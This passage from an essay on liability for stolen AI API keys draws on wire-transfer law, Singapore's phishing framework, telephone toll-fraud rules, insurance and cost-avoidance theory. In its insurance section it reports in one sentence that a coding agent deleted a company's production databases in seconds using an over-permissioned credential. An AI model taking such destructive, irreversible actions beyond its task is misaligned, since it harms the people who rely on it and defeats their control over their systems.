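Under Article 4A, a judge decides after a theft which precautions the bank should have taken, whereas Singapore's regulators listed firms' duties in advance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) proposed their plan for consumers' phishing losses in IMDA's *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams* (2023). It took effect on December 16, 2024, through guidelines under which the regulators expect firms to bear losses that result from breaching their duties, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). Rahmat Lim's *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024) explains that the plan covers banks, certain payment companies and mobile phone operators.

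The regulators call their method a "waterfall". The bank pays if it breached any of its duties, such as notifying the customer of outgoing payments. Otherwise, the phone company pays if it breached one of its own duties, such as filtering scam text messages. If both met all their duties, the consumer gets nothing under the framework, according to an infographic from IMDA.

Banks come first because they can stop money from leaving, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS and IMDA consult on shared framework against phishing*. Phone companies have a supporting role because banks text their customers. Charltons Quantum reports that some respondents to the consultation wanted the firms to share losses or have their liability capped, but the regulators kept the original order. After the consultation, the regulators also required banks to watch for fraud, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement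 shared responsibility framework for phishing scams* (2024).

In Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams* (2023), Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the central bank, said that the prospect of payouts gives everyone involved a reason to be vigilant. That seems right for the firms, but the waterfall doesn't depend on how careful the victim was. A careless victim can recover if the bank missed a duty, while a careful victim can't if the bank met every duty. The regulators addressed consumers' precautions separately by revising another set of guidelines. Britain, by contrast, makes payment firms reimburse most scam victims whether or not a firm broke a rule.

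A waterfall for AI keys could put the provider first, as the gatekeeper, and any company that stored the key second. After the theft of AI keys from Railway, for example, the provider would have paid for the losses if it had missed one of its duties. Otherwise, Railway would have paid if it had broken a rule about storing keys. Customers wouldn't have had to work out which company to sue.

### Two plans for dividing telephone fraud

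Some victims of toll fraud wanted a similar system in the early 1990s. The FCC described two of their proposals in the 1993 notice that never led to a rule.

One proposal came from a group led by the Securities Industry Association, which represented Wall Street firms. It would have required long-distance companies to offer monitoring at a price based on its cost. The customer would set the level of traffic that counted as unusual, and the telephone company would watch for it and block calls on request. The company would pay for fraud if it didn't warn the customer within 30 minutes of traffic passing that level, or if it ignored a request to restrict service. The customer would pay if it didn't buy the monitoring, or if it bought the monitoring and ignored a warning.

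Comerica would have broken this rule even though it contacted Experi-Metal within half an hour of J.P. Morgan Chase's call, because by then the thief had been sending wires for about four hours. A 30-minute deadline only helps if it starts when the unusual activity begins. If it starts when a person notices, a company can avoid breaching it by not monitoring for unusual activity.

The other plan was already in force in Florida. From February 1993, a payphone owner there who bought call screening was not liable for the kinds of fraudulent call that screening should stop. The local telephone company had to pay if the screening it sold failed, and a long-distance company had to pay if it failed to check a call against the local company's database. The payphone owner only had to report the disputed charges in writing by the date the bill was due. Florida wanted the FCC to adopt the same rule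 nationally. That rule would have helped the payphone company Ascom, which had to pay Sprint and then claim against New York Telephone.

Telephone companies objected that deciding who pays after a fraud does nothing to prevent it. They also predicted that making them guarantee the screening would raise its price, so fewer payphone owners would buy it and fraud would increase. According to the FCC, opponents of the plan reported that only a minority of payphone owners in some areas bought screening. The first objection ignores how the prospect of paying affects a company's behavior. The second is a real danger if the protection is optional, but much less so if it comes with every account.

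### What a standard for AI keys could list

Article 4A doesn't apply to an AI provider's bill, because a request to an AI model isn't an order to a bank to pay money. A new rule could borrow Article 4A's structure and draw on the cases for what to list. The table combines these ideas into one possible standard, with numbers that are only illustrative.

| Duty | Who has it | What that side pays if it fails | Closest model |
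|---|---|---|---|
| Put a hard limit on each account, based on its past spending, unless the customer opts out on record | Provider | Everything above the limit that should have applied | The daily limits that Choice Escrow refused |
| Obey any restriction the customer has put on record, and add no new powers to a key without consent | Provider | Usage that a working restriction would have blocked | Article 4A; Florida's payphone rule |
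| Warn the customer within 30 minutes of usage far outside the account's pattern | Provider | Usage that a timely warning would have prevented | The securities industry's plan; Patco |
| Cut off a key when the customer reports a theft, including jobs already running | Provider | All later usage | Regulation E; Experi-Metal |
| Keep a working contact for warnings, and act on them | Customer | Usage after a reasonable time to respond | The securities industry's plan |
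| Report a theft within a day of learning of it | Customer | Usage that an earlier report would have prevented | Regulation E |

If both sides met every duty, the customer would pay for what the thief spent up to the limit, unless the customer could show that the key had leaked from the provider's side. Unlike Article 4A, this standard would charge each side only for the part of the loss that its own failure allowed.

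The table doesn't include a duty to keep a key secret. Under Regulation E and in Singapore, the victim's carelessness doesn't increase the loss the victim bears. Omitting this duty avoids disputes over how a key leaked. The customer would still have a reason to be careful, because it would pay for a thief's usage up to the limit.

It also doesn't require a second proof of identity. In 2005, federal bank regulators advised that a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions, such as moving money to other people, and a bare API key is no stronger than a password. But an agent working overnight has nobody there to enter a code from a token, so a standard for keys would have to rely more on limits and monitoring, which work without a person present.

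Basing the limit on each account's past spending avoids Ocean Bank's mistake of using one setting for everybody. A team that normally spends $180 a month might start with a limit of $360. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents would need a much higher limit, and might reasonably choose to have none. Its provider's duty to warn would then matter more, because there would be no limit to stop a thief.

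### The $82,314 theft under this standard

The three developers in Mexico would have owed $50 or nothing under the card rule, but if losses followed each side's conduct, their share would depend heavily on the facts of the theft. If the thieves spent at a steady rate over the 48 hours, the bill grew by about $1,715 an hour.

If the provider never set a limit, it would pay about $81,950, which is everything above the $360 that a limit would have allowed. The developers would pay the $360, even if they had published the key by mistake.

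Now suppose the provider had set the limit, the developers had knowingly turned it off, and the provider never warned them. At the steady rate, the thieves would have spent $180, a normal month's bill, in about six minutes. If that level of use triggered the duty to warn and the provider took its full 30 minutes, the thieves would have spent about $857 more before the warning arrived. If the developers then needed an hour to see the warning and revoke the key, the total would have reached about $2,750. The developers would owe that amount because a timely warning couldn't have prevented it, and the provider would bear the other $79,560 or so.

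If the provider had sent the warning on time and nobody had read it for two days, the developers would owe almost all of the $82,314. That result follows Choice Escrow and would probably bankrupt a team of three. A judge who followed Experi-Metal might still ask whether a provider that dealt fairly would have kept serving an account that was spending nearly 7,000 times its normal amount. A rule could settle that question in advance by requiring the provider to suspend the key if nobody replied to a warning within a few hours. Customers who run long jobs might dislike this, so the rule would need its own opt-out.

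The developers' complaint that Google lacked basic guardrails fits the first of these versions. If Google could show that it offered a working limit and the developers declined it, their case would look much more like Choice Escrow's.

### The cost of proving who failed

A conduct rule requires somebody to find out what happened, which can cost more than a small customer has lost. Experi-Metal's trial took six days, and eleven Comerica employees testified. Patco's case was still unfinished three years after the theft. Bernstein Shur (2014), the law firm that represented Patco, wrote that few courts had published decisions about fraud under Article 4A. It suggested that a typical loss might not justify the cost of a lawsuit and that many victims might settle with their banks before suing.

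In 2012, a California escrow company that had lost nearly $400,000 reached a settlement that covered the loss and its legal fees, though KrebsOnSecurity described this as unusual. A customer who loses in court may also have to pay the bank's legal costs. In Choice Escrow's case, the Eighth Circuit allowed the bank to pursue those costs under its contract with the customer. Legal experts told KrebsOnSecurity that this would probably discourage other victims from suing. A developer with a $10,000 AI bill would have even less reason to take the risk.

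Evidence can also disappear. After the theft, Patco hired a consultant whose scan found the remains of a password-stealing program and deleted the file needed to learn what the program had captured. The bank used this to argue that nobody could be sure how the thieves had got in. A small company that finds an intruder on its server would probably also delete evidence, since the natural response is to clean up.

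A rule can reduce these costs by making the provider prove that it met its duties, as Article 4A does for banks. That burden was decisive in Experi-Metal. An AI provider could also meet it fairly cheaply, because it already has a record of each request and could keep records of each limit and warning. Under a list like the one above, a customer could start a claim just by reporting the theft. Most disputes would then be about times and settings, which are easier to check than whether a company's security was good enough.

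Someone still has to check whether each side met its duties. The FCC asked in 1993 who should pay for arbitration in such disputes but never settled the question. In Singapore, according to IMDA's infographic, a phone company assesses for itself whether it has met its duties. This is quick and cheap, but the company has an obvious reason to find in its own favor. A regulator or an independent office that could order small refunds, as the California commission did for the flower shop, would suit AI customers better than an arbitrator whose fees might exceed the bill.

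### Uncertain results

A rule that depends on reasonableness can also give different answers in similar cases. *Bank ACH Fraud Victims Get Mixed Rulings*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, compared the Experi-Metal judgment with the trial court's ruling against Patco less than two months later. Thieves had stolen both companies' login details, but only Experi-Metal won. The First Circuit then reversed the Patco ruling on facts that were mostly undisputed.

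Courts differed even on whether a bank must monitor for fraud. The Michigan judge wasn't convinced that banks like Comerica had to do so in January 2009. The First Circuit faulted Ocean Bank for not reviewing suspicious transfers in May 2009, partly because its software had identified them. A bank without such software might have been in a stronger position. An AI provider could likewise decide not to build a fraud detector, for fear that a court might hold the detector's warnings against it.

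A list of mandatory duties removes that incentive, because a provider that builds nothing breaches the list. It also lets both sides predict their liability and insure against it, as the drafters of Article 4A wanted. But a company can follow a list without achieving much. Ocean Bank chose its vendor's "Premium" package in response to the regulators' advice, then ignored the results. A regulator would also have to revise a list for AI keys often, perhaps every year, because agents' behavior and thieves' methods change quickly.

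Comparing providers with one another has a weakness. Article 4A considers the security that similar banks generally use, so customers benefit when some banks do better than others. But if no AI provider set a hard limit by default, a provider without one could say it was following normal industry practice.

### Waivers that small customers accept

A provider could escape most of its duties if customers routinely waived them. Article 4A allows this because a customer who refuses a reasonable procedure is bound by the one it chose. An AI provider could add a checkbox to its sign-up page that declines a spending limit and accepts responsibility for all usage. Customers in a hurry would tick it, and the provider could then argue that they had made the same choice as Choice Escrow.

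The contract may have mattered too much in Experi-Metal. Before the trial, the lawyer David Navetta told KrebsOnSecurity (2011) that the judge had found Comerica's security reasonable without examining it, because Experi-Metal had agreed in a contract that it was. If courts did the same with AI contracts, providers would add a clause in which customers agreed that the provider's security was reasonable.

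Article 4A has some safeguards against this. The procedure the customer refused must have been reasonable for that customer, so a bank can't protect itself by offering something the customer could never use. Choice Escrow said dual control was impractical for an office where one person often worked alone, but it still lost, so this safeguard may not help very small firms much. BancorpSouth had at least explained the risk, repeated its advice and answered the company's questions by email, none of which a checkbox does.

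A rule for AI keys could make waivers harder to obtain. It could invalidate any waiver given when the customer opened the account, or require the provider to state the largest bill the customer might face. It could also adopt the card rule's ten-card exception, so that only larger companies could negotiate away the protection. Smaller customers could raise their limits for a particular job, and the old limit would return when the job ended. A developer who needed $2,000 of usage for a weekend could then have it without exposing the account to an $82,000 theft the following month.

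## The view that contracts, competition and insurance should settle it

Some people would let customers choose their own protection, because a developer who needs $2,000 of usage for one weekend would choose differently from a laboratory that runs thousands of agents every night. The law would enforce whatever the provider and the customer agreed, providers would compete by offering better protection, and customers who wanted more could buy insurance.

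A mandatory liability cap is in effect an insurance policy that every customer has to buy, because the provider recovers the cost through its prices. A company that guards its keys well and could absorb the loss from a theft may not want that insurance. If a limit stops a company's product from working on its busiest day, the company may lose more than a thief would have taken, and it knows this better than a regulator does. A single rule could repeat Ocean Bank's mistake of applying one security setting to all its business customers. Legal rules can also stay the same for decades, as the $50 card limit has since 1970, while Google revised its main cloud terms at least six times in 2026.

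Telephone companies made similar arguments when businesses asked the FCC for protection from toll fraud. According to the FCC's 1993 notice, Southwestern Bell said nobody had shown that customers lacked the information or options they needed to guard against fraud. Bell Atlantic said that customers chose their own equipment, so they and their vendors should bear the risk if it failed.

### The liability caps that AT&T sold

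AT&T's NetProtect plans are the best precedent for this view. In its 2001 ruling against Gerri Murphy Realty, the FCC found that the plans gave customers reasonable options and good incentives to secure and monitor their telephones.

| Plan | Most the customer owed for fraud | Discount if the customer found the fraud first | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (the default) | $25,000 for calls before AT&T's warning | 50% | Free |
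| Plus | $2,000 for calls before AT&T's warning | 50% | $110 to install and $11 a month per location in 2012 |
| Premium | $0, until two hours after notice of the fraud | Not needed | No published price found |

The discount rewarded customers for checking their own accounts, which neither the $50 card rule nor today's AI contracts do. Under a similar default, the three developers in Mexico would have owed at most $25,000 of their $82,314 bill for usage before a warning, or perhaps $12,500 if they had noticed the theft before Google did. Even the smaller amount is more than five years of their normal spending. The $2,000 cap would have suited them much better, but they would have had to know to buy it.

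The plans improved over time. Datastream Cowboy (1992), in the hackers' newsletter *Phrack World News*, reprinted a United Press International report on the launch of NetProtect. At launch, the free plan consisted of round-the-clock monitoring, and AT&T intended to charge for the plan with the $25,000 cap. By the time of the Gerri Murphy Realty ruling, every customer got that cap free. Sprint had announced a rival program six weeks before AT&T's launch, but its customers needed $30,000 a month in calls to qualify, while AT&T set no minimum.

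Competition probably helped, but the threat of regulation may have too. Pacific Mutual, an insurer that had suffered toll fraud, had already asked the FCC to make telephone companies share the losses, and the FCC held a hearing on the subject five months after the launch. AI providers face less of this pressure because no agency supervises their billing.

The State of Illinois' *Toll Fraud* (2012), a bulletin for state agencies, lists the Plus plan at $132 a year. If a customer would otherwise have owed $25,000 for a theft, the plan would have saved money as long as thefts that large happened more than once in about 170 years, ignoring the installation fee. After each theft, the cap was restored once the location had gone 30 days without fraud, but it was $2,000 higher, so a location that was hacked repeatedly lost some of its protection each time.

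Nobody appears to have published how many customers bought the paid plans. In 1993 the FCC asked whether such programs were available to small businesses as well as large ones, and whether they worked, but it never issued an order with the answers.

The plans also had a large gap. Gerri Murphy Realty was on Basic, yet AT&T sued it for about $90,000. The FCC didn't explain how the $25,000 cap applied to that bill. The most likely explanation is that many of the calls came after AT&T's warning, when the cap no longer protected the agency. According to the Illinois bulletin, Plus customers also remained liable for all fraud after the first warning until they fixed the problem and AT&T closed the case. This condition would be fairer for API keys, because a customer can revoke a key in minutes. It would still need an exception for charges that the provider's systems allow after the key is revoked.

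AT&T's approach resembled the conduct rules for wire transfers, except that AT&T wrote the conditions. In a December 1995 product manual, AT&T committed to selling reduced liability to customers who adopted its prescribed security measures. It also promised that its staff would explain the trade-off between security and ease of use, and what customers would owe if thieves used their systems (AT&T, 1995).

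By 2005, at least one AT&T business contract, which appears in a securities filing, gave similar protection without a separate plan. AT&T charged for use by the customer and its "Users", a term that excluded intruders who got in without the customer's knowledge despite its "commercially reasonable steps" to keep them out. Under this clause, Chartways would still have had to pay because it took no precautions, but Perkin-Elmer might not have. The clause may have been AT&T's usual wording rather than a concession to one customer, but either way it shows that a seller can exclude careful customers' theft losses from its bills without any law requiring it.

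### What insurance pays for stolen AI usage

A company with cyber insurance may not be covered for AI charges run up by a thief. Coalition, a cyber insurer, says that a general cyber policy doesn't cover what it calls service fraud, in which intruders run up charges on a business's computing services. Policies also often let customers choose which types of cover to buy. Travelers' *CyberRisk Tech Coverage* (2020) provides only the types that have a limit listed in the customer's own schedule.

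Four kinds of insurance might pay:

- **Service fraud cover.** Coalition's *What is Service Fraud coverage* describes cover for fraudulent charges on cloud, software and internet telephone services, including a criminal who "runs up a tab" on an Amazon Web Services account. Stolen usage of an AI model sold through the cloud should fit that description, though a lower limit may apply.
- **Telephone fraud cover.** Insurers sell this for cases like one described by the insurance broker EPIC (2020), in which a business discovered $50,000 of fraudulent international calls only when its monthly statement arrived. Cover written for telephone charges probably wouldn't extend to an AI bill.
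- **Crime insurance.** This usually covers stolen money and property, including some thefts by computer. PropertyCasualty360's *Hacked! Commercial Communication Risks* (2014) discusses whether such a policy covers unauthorized use of a company's telephone lines and notes that some people may doubt that the computer fraud section applies.
- **AI-specific cover.** Carrier Management (2025) reported in July 2025 that the insurer QBE would cover the increased service fees when thieves use a customer's AI access, as well as the cost of retraining a compromised model.

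Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that a QBE policy with $5 million of total cover would pay only about $250,000 for LLMjacking. That is 5% of the policy, although brokers and documents cited in the same article put the limit at roughly 10%. A company with that policy and one of the million-dollar bills that security firms describe would still owe about $750,000. With a $1 million policy and the same 5% limit, the Mexican team would have had $50,000 of cover and owed the remaining $32,314.

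QBE says it is "not retreating" from AI risks and that its changes add protection for particular new dangers. That is fair if the alternative was a policy that didn't mention stolen AI usage. But brokers and lawyers told the Financial Times they were uneasy that insurers could extend such ceilings to other AI risks. AIG, a larger insurer, has asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from corporate policies.

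Small thefts can also fall below the retention, the amount a customer must pay before the insurer pays anything. In an example from Coalition, a nonprofit lost $48,084 to service fraud and paid the first $25,000 itself. With that retention, the software architect who opened a $25,000 AI bill and the Canadian business owner with a $10,000 one would have received nothing. Insurers use retentions partly to discourage carelessness and partly to avoid handling many small claims, but a tiny company may have to bear its whole loss as a result.

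Insurers can at least ask for better security. In its guidance on LLMjacking, QBE recommends replacing API keys every 30 to 90 days and lists shared keys and a lack of usage monitoring among the warning signs. Many companies would fall short of this guidance, since GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets that were valid in 2022 still worked in 2026. Charging those companies higher premiums would give them a reason to improve that neither a liability cap nor a flat surcharge provides.

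To price this coverage, insurers have to know how likely a theft is and how much it might cost. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, from an association of privacy professionals, explains that insurers learn what to cover from claims that arrive over many years, and that AI hasn't been common for long enough. Stolen usage is also hard to price because the losses can vary so much. PropertyCasualty360 discusses a court case over stolen cell phone identification numbers, in which the charges could have been far higher or lower depending on how quickly the thieves programmed the phones. Losses on an AI account without a hard limit are similarly unpredictable. A customer whose account stops at $500 a month is much easier to insure, so private insurance would work better if more providers enforced limits.

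Insurance also does little to make providers careful. If the insurer pays the whole bill, the provider still receives full price for the stolen usage, and the customer has less reason to complain. An insurer can often take over its customer's claim against the provider, but it is then bound by the same contract, including the limit on damages.

Insurance against credential theft may not cover losses when no credential was stolen. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, using a credential with more permissions than it needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* QBE's LLMjacking cover applies when thieves use stolen credentials, so PocketOS would have needed a different policy.

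### Sellers that promise to forgive charges

At least one cloud company has promised refunds in advance. Fly.io, which rents out servers, announced in *Accident Forgiveness* that it would refund unexpected charges to any customer with a paid support contract, "(almost) no questions asked". Its policy page, *Public Cloud Billing Doesn't Have to Be Terrifying*, gives the examples of an automated system that leaves a set of servers running and a person who types an extra zero. The promise covers "any unintended charges", which seems broad enough to include charges run up by a thief. Fly.io argues that charging customers for mistakes is bad business, and asks why a company that can detect a problem usually sends an alert instead of fixing it.

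Google makes a narrower promise about cryptojacking. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, a customer can receive up to $1 million in credits in any 12 months if Google's security service fails to detect an attack and warn the customer. The customer must subscribe to one of the service's higher tiers, follow Google's list of security practices and file a claim within 30 days of the attack's start. A customer who took three weeks to notice, as METR did with its stolen key, would have about nine days left to claim.

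Google's program covers only the cost of rented virtual machines, so a customer might get a refund if a thief used their account to mine cryptocurrency, but not if the thief used it to run Gemini. Google product manager Tim Peacock wrote in the announcement that a single mining attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days, and that the promise would strengthen customers' confidence in Google's ability to detect one. Both reasons also apply to stolen AI usage.

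Security companies make similar offers. Arkose Labs' *$1 million SMS Toll Fraud Warranty* covers the telephone company charges a business incurs when criminals make its website send large numbers of text messages, usually to numbers that earn the criminals a fee. A security company that monitors API keys could offer the same kind of warranty.

As of December 2026, no company that sells access to its own AI models appears to have publicly promised to forgive charges for stolen usage. Providers sometimes refund customers, but a customer can't choose a provider based on an unannounced refund policy. AT&T told the FCC in the early 1990s that it forgave fraudulent charges only when it was at fault or when a compromise would maximize what it recovered. AI providers may follow a similar policy, which would make sense for them but be of little use to a customer trying to plan ahead.

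### Whether customers can choose

The market may need more time. According to the United Press International report, the telephone industry recognized the size of the fraud problem in 1985, and AT&T launched NetProtect seven years later. Sysdig named LLMjacking only in 2024. But AI bills can grow much faster than telephone bills did, and many small customers could go bankrupt during a seven-year wait.

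Customers also won't pay for protection from a risk they don't know about, and many of the telephone and Maps-key victims didn't know about theirs. Someone who has spent $180 a month for a year has no obvious reason to expect an $82,000 bill. Companies with security staff are much more likely to know the risk, so this part of the argument is stronger for them.

Even customers who know the risk will find it hard to compare providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similar standard terms on stolen usage, and none of them publishes theft or refund figures. Most customers choose a provider for the quality and price of its models. A slightly better theft clause is unlikely to change that choice, so providers have little reason to compete on it.

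Large customers can negotiate, but this doesn't always win them much protection. The state of Illinois bought telephone service for its agencies under a contract with AT&T that included Basic monitoring. According to the state's bulletin, the agencies were still liable for the cost of fraudulent calls unless they paid extra for Plus. A three-person company has no such bargaining power, and it can't easily buy an insurance policy designed for a firm that needs $5 million of cover.

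Some of these problems have remedies that leave the terms to the market. The law could require each provider to state, before a customer creates a key, the largest bill a thief could run up with it. It could also require providers to publish the number of reported thefts and the share of stolen charges they refunded, so that journalists and insurers could compare providers. Such disclosure would be close to the warning rule the FCC proposed in 1993, and would cost providers much less than a cap. It would not help customers who ignored the warning, and if every provider kept the same harsh terms, informed customers would still have no better option.

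## Who can stop the loss most cheaply

The four views disagree partly over whether the customer or the provider can prevent or limit a theft at lower cost. Only the customer decides where to keep a key, and only the provider can stop a request as it arrives, so the useful comparison is between the cost of each side's precautions and the loss they prevent.

### What the economic theory recommends

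Guido Calabresi, a law professor who later became a federal judge, made this comparison central to the study of accident law. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) describe an efficient rule as one that minimizes the total cost of the harm accidents do and the effort people spend avoiding them. This usually means putting the harm on the least-cost avoider, which Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that Calabresi also counted the costs of insurance and running the rule itself.

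Calabresi and Melamed also advise that when nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, the loss should fall on whichever side can more easily correct a mistake by persuading or paying the other to take care. Suppose the law made providers pay for thefts, but customers could prevent most of them for a few dollars. A provider could offer every customer a discount for storing keys safely by changing its standard terms once. If the law made customers pay and the provider was the cheaper avoider, thousands of customers would each have to ask for a spending limit, and a team that spends $180 a month has little influence. Uncertainty therefore favors putting the loss on the provider.

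If negotiating cost nothing and everyone knew the risks, the initial rule on who bears losses wouldn't affect which precautions people took, because customers would pay providers for any protection worth having. Defenders of private contracts rely on a similar argument. Levitin's *Private Disordering* (2011) argues that it fails for payment cards because there are too many participants to bargain. As a result, the networks' rules often put fraud losses on the party least able to leave when prices rise, even if that party can do little about fraud. A customer whose product depends on one company's AI model is in a similar position.

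Calabresi and Hirschoff, also writing in 1972, compared this approach with the Learned Hand test, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. A court that uses the Hand test has to work out those costs itself. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court decides only which side was in the better position to compare the costs and act on the answer, and makes that side pay. A provider can count thefts across all its accounts, while most customers have never had one, so the provider is better placed to decide whether a spending limit is worthwhile. But the customer knows better what it would lose if the limit stopped its product from working.

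Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin applied the same kind of analysis to consumer payments in 1987, using three principles. Loss spreading favors the party that can divide a loss among many people, loss reduction favors the party that can prevent it cheaply, and loss imposition favors rules that are cheap to enforce. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* quotes their conclusion that if only the bank can reduce a loss, it should pay regardless of fault. If the consumer can help too, they concluded, both should pay fixed shares, with "a relatively low limit on the consumer portion". They opposed asking who had been negligent, which is the main difference between their approach and the conduct rules that govern wire transfers.

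Several more recent writers also doubt that a single party should bear the whole loss. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if several parties can each reduce a loss, any party that bears none of it will probably spend too little on prevention. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, would divide responsibility among the agent's provider, the platform and the account holder according to who is best placed to prevent, monitor or control each risk. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues more skeptically that no single party in the card system is likely to be the cheapest avoider, so many companies have to coordinate, and that a public body is unlikely to plan this better than they can. This argument is more convincing for cards, where a payment passes through several companies, than for a provider that sells its own model directly and can set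 a limit on its own.

### What each side knows and controls

| | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Before a theft | Decides how many keys to create, where to store them and which programs get them. Knows roughly what its planned work should cost. | Decides what a key can open, whether it expires and whether the account has a hard limit. Knows how often thieves steal keys across all accounts. |
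| During a theft | Knows which jobs it started, but may see the charges hours late. Can revoke the key once it notices. | Sees each request, its source and the running total. Can slow or stop the account, but doesn't know whether the customer meant to send the requests. |
| After a theft | Has the laptops and server logs that may show how the thief got in. Can replace the key and repair its own systems. | Has the full record of usage. Decides whether to collect the bill, and can fix a weakness for every customer at once. |

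The customer can do more than the provider to make a theft unlikely, but the provider can do much more to limit the damage once a thief has the key. For payments, Facciolo similarly separates precautions taken before the first unauthorized transaction from those taken after it. The distinction matters more for AI keys because thieves can spend so quickly.

During a theft, the provider can see the unusual traffic but doesn't know whether it is genuine. It can warn the customer, who knows what is genuine but often can't see the traffic. The warning costs almost nothing, but suspending the key if nobody replies can be expensive when the traffic is genuine.

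Customers who can see the charges may still not look at them. Facciolo repeats a story from an internet security blog about a man who found in his late mother's bank records that a pornography website had been taking $75 a month for five years. Neither of his parents had noticed. Rules that rely on customers to read their statements require more attention than many customers give.

### A worked example

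The numbers in this example are invented, though the theft is close in size to the bill the developers in Mexico received. Each year, 1% of accounts have a key stolen, and without a spending limit, a thief runs up $80,000 in charges. The provider can set a default hard limit, which costs it $20 per account per year and reduces the loss from a theft to $2,000. The customer can protect the key more carefully, which costs $5 a year and halves the risk of a theft. For now, the whole bill counts as a real loss.

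| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected theft loss | Total per account per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 1% of $80,000 = $800 | $800 |
| Customer care only | $5 | 0.5% of $80,000 = $400 | $405 |
| Hard limit only | $20 | 1% of $2,000 = $20 | $40 |
| Both | $25 | 0.5% of $2,000 = $10 | $35 |

Taking both precautions is cheapest, but most of the savings come from the limit. Adding a limit to a careful customer's account saves $370 a year after its cost, while taking care with an account that already has a limit saves only $5.

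In the next table, each side takes a precaution only if it saves that side more than it costs. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) uses a similar method to compare rules that put the whole loss on one party with rules that divide it. In that paper, each party either takes a precaution or doesn't.

| Who pays for a theft | Does the customer take care? | Does the provider set a limit? | Total per account per year |
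|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays everything | Yes. It spends $5 to save $400. | No. The limit would save the provider nothing. | $405 |
| Provider pays everything | No. Care would save the customer nothing. | Yes. It spends $20 to save $780. | $40 |
| Customer pays the first $50 | No. It would spend $5 to save 25 cents. | Yes. It spends $20 to save $780. | $40 |
| Customer pays the first $1,500 | Yes. It spends $5 to save $7.50. | Yes. It spends $20 to save $390. | $35 |

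Only the $1,500 share gives both sides a reason to act. Each side has that reason whatever the other does, because the customer saves $7.50 by taking care even if the provider sets no limit, and the provider saves at least $390 by setting one even if the customer is careless.

Any customer's share between about $1,000 and $76,000, including the $25,000 that AT&T's free plan left with its customers, would make both sides act in this example. The best choice is probably near the bottom of that range, because a larger share would add nothing to the incentives and would leave customers owing far more whenever a limit failed. Even $1,500 is more than eight months of normal spending for the Mexican team, though a laboratory would hardly notice it.

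A careful customer who pays for every theft would save $390 a year with a limit that costs $20. If customers knew this and providers sold limits, customers would buy them, and the total would fall to $35 without any change in the law. The contract view depends on that bargain. If customers don't know the risk or no provider offers the limit, the added cost is $370 per account per year in this example. Making the provider pay for everything would make customers careless, but that would add only $5.

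Collection costs could easily cancel out that $5 difference. If careful customers have one theft a year among every 200 accounts, saving $5 per account is worth $1,000 per theft. Collecting a $1,500 share from an angry customer might cost $1,000 in staff time and lawyers' letters. If it did, having the provider pay everything would be just as good.

Customers may also take care even when they owe very little. Facciolo describes the law professor Ronald Mann's argument that consumers who bear none of the loss still have reasons to be careful, such as the hassle of reversing charges and doubts that the bank will pay. In one example, a customer who pays the first $50 would spend $5 on care if a theft also caused $950 of other trouble. Replacing a key could easily cost a company $950, though it probably wouldn't cost a hobbyist that much. Facciolo objects that Mann's argument fails for losses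 that customers could prevent by checking their accounts, but he still concludes that small account holders should have rules modeled on those for credit cards.

The Stack, a technology news site, points out that METR's access to the models was free, so moral hazard may partly explain why METR was slow to notice its stolen key. But the developer that bore the loss had also offered no way to set a limit, perhaps because it thought a research group's free key posed little risk.

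### Why a court shouldn't have to find the cheapest avoider

A court could instead decide after each theft who could have prevented it most cheaply. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, explain why this can make both sides careless, a result they call a "tragedy of common safety". They study accidents that either of two parties could prevent alone. If neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict whom the court will blame. Each then has a reason to save money on precautions and hope that the other will prevent the accident or have to pay for it.

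A provider in that position might expect a court to blame the customer for publishing the key, while the customer might expect the court to blame the provider for not setting a limit. The $1,500 share avoids this problem because each side knows in advance what it will owe. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa found that fixed shares also generally fail when it is wasteful for both sides to take precautions, but in this example it is worthwhile for both to act.

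They prefer direct regulation, with fines for anyone who skips a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows. A law requiring every provider to set a default limit would apply this approach to AI accounts. They acknowledge assuming an ideal regulator, and a real one might choose the wrong limit or listen too much to the companies it regulates.

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* argues that a party that pays only when it has been careless has no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does, as long as it does it carefully. This is another problem for rules based on conduct, because a provider that met every duty on a list would ignore the thefts that still happened when deciding how many high-limit accounts to open. The list in the section on conduct would partly avoid this problem for customers. They would pay for usage up to the limit even when careful,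 so they would have a reason to delete keys they no longer need.

### When the answer changes

**Care might prevent almost every theft.** In the example, if the customer's care prevented more than about 97% of thefts, that alone would make the limit cost more than it saved, and it would be efficient for the customer to pay the whole loss. The credential-holder view depends most on this assumption. It is plausible for a company with one key in a secure vault, but not for customers whose keys were stolen from a hosting company like Railway, or for those who put Maps keys on their websites as Google had instructed.

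Thefts might be much rarer. If thieves stole keys from only one account in 5,000 each year, care alone would cost $13 per account and a limit alone about $20. A limit alone is cheapest when thieves steal keys from between about one account in 2,500 and one in 200 each year, and care is worth adding only above that rate. Only the providers have the figures to show which range is realistic.

**Care might cost more.** A developer can move a key out of public code in a few minutes, but a company with hundreds of keys might need new software and someone to run it. Once there is a limit, halving the risk saves $10 a year, so it isn't worth $15. The $1,500 share works fairly well in this case, because a customer who saves only $7.50 by taking care won't spend $15.

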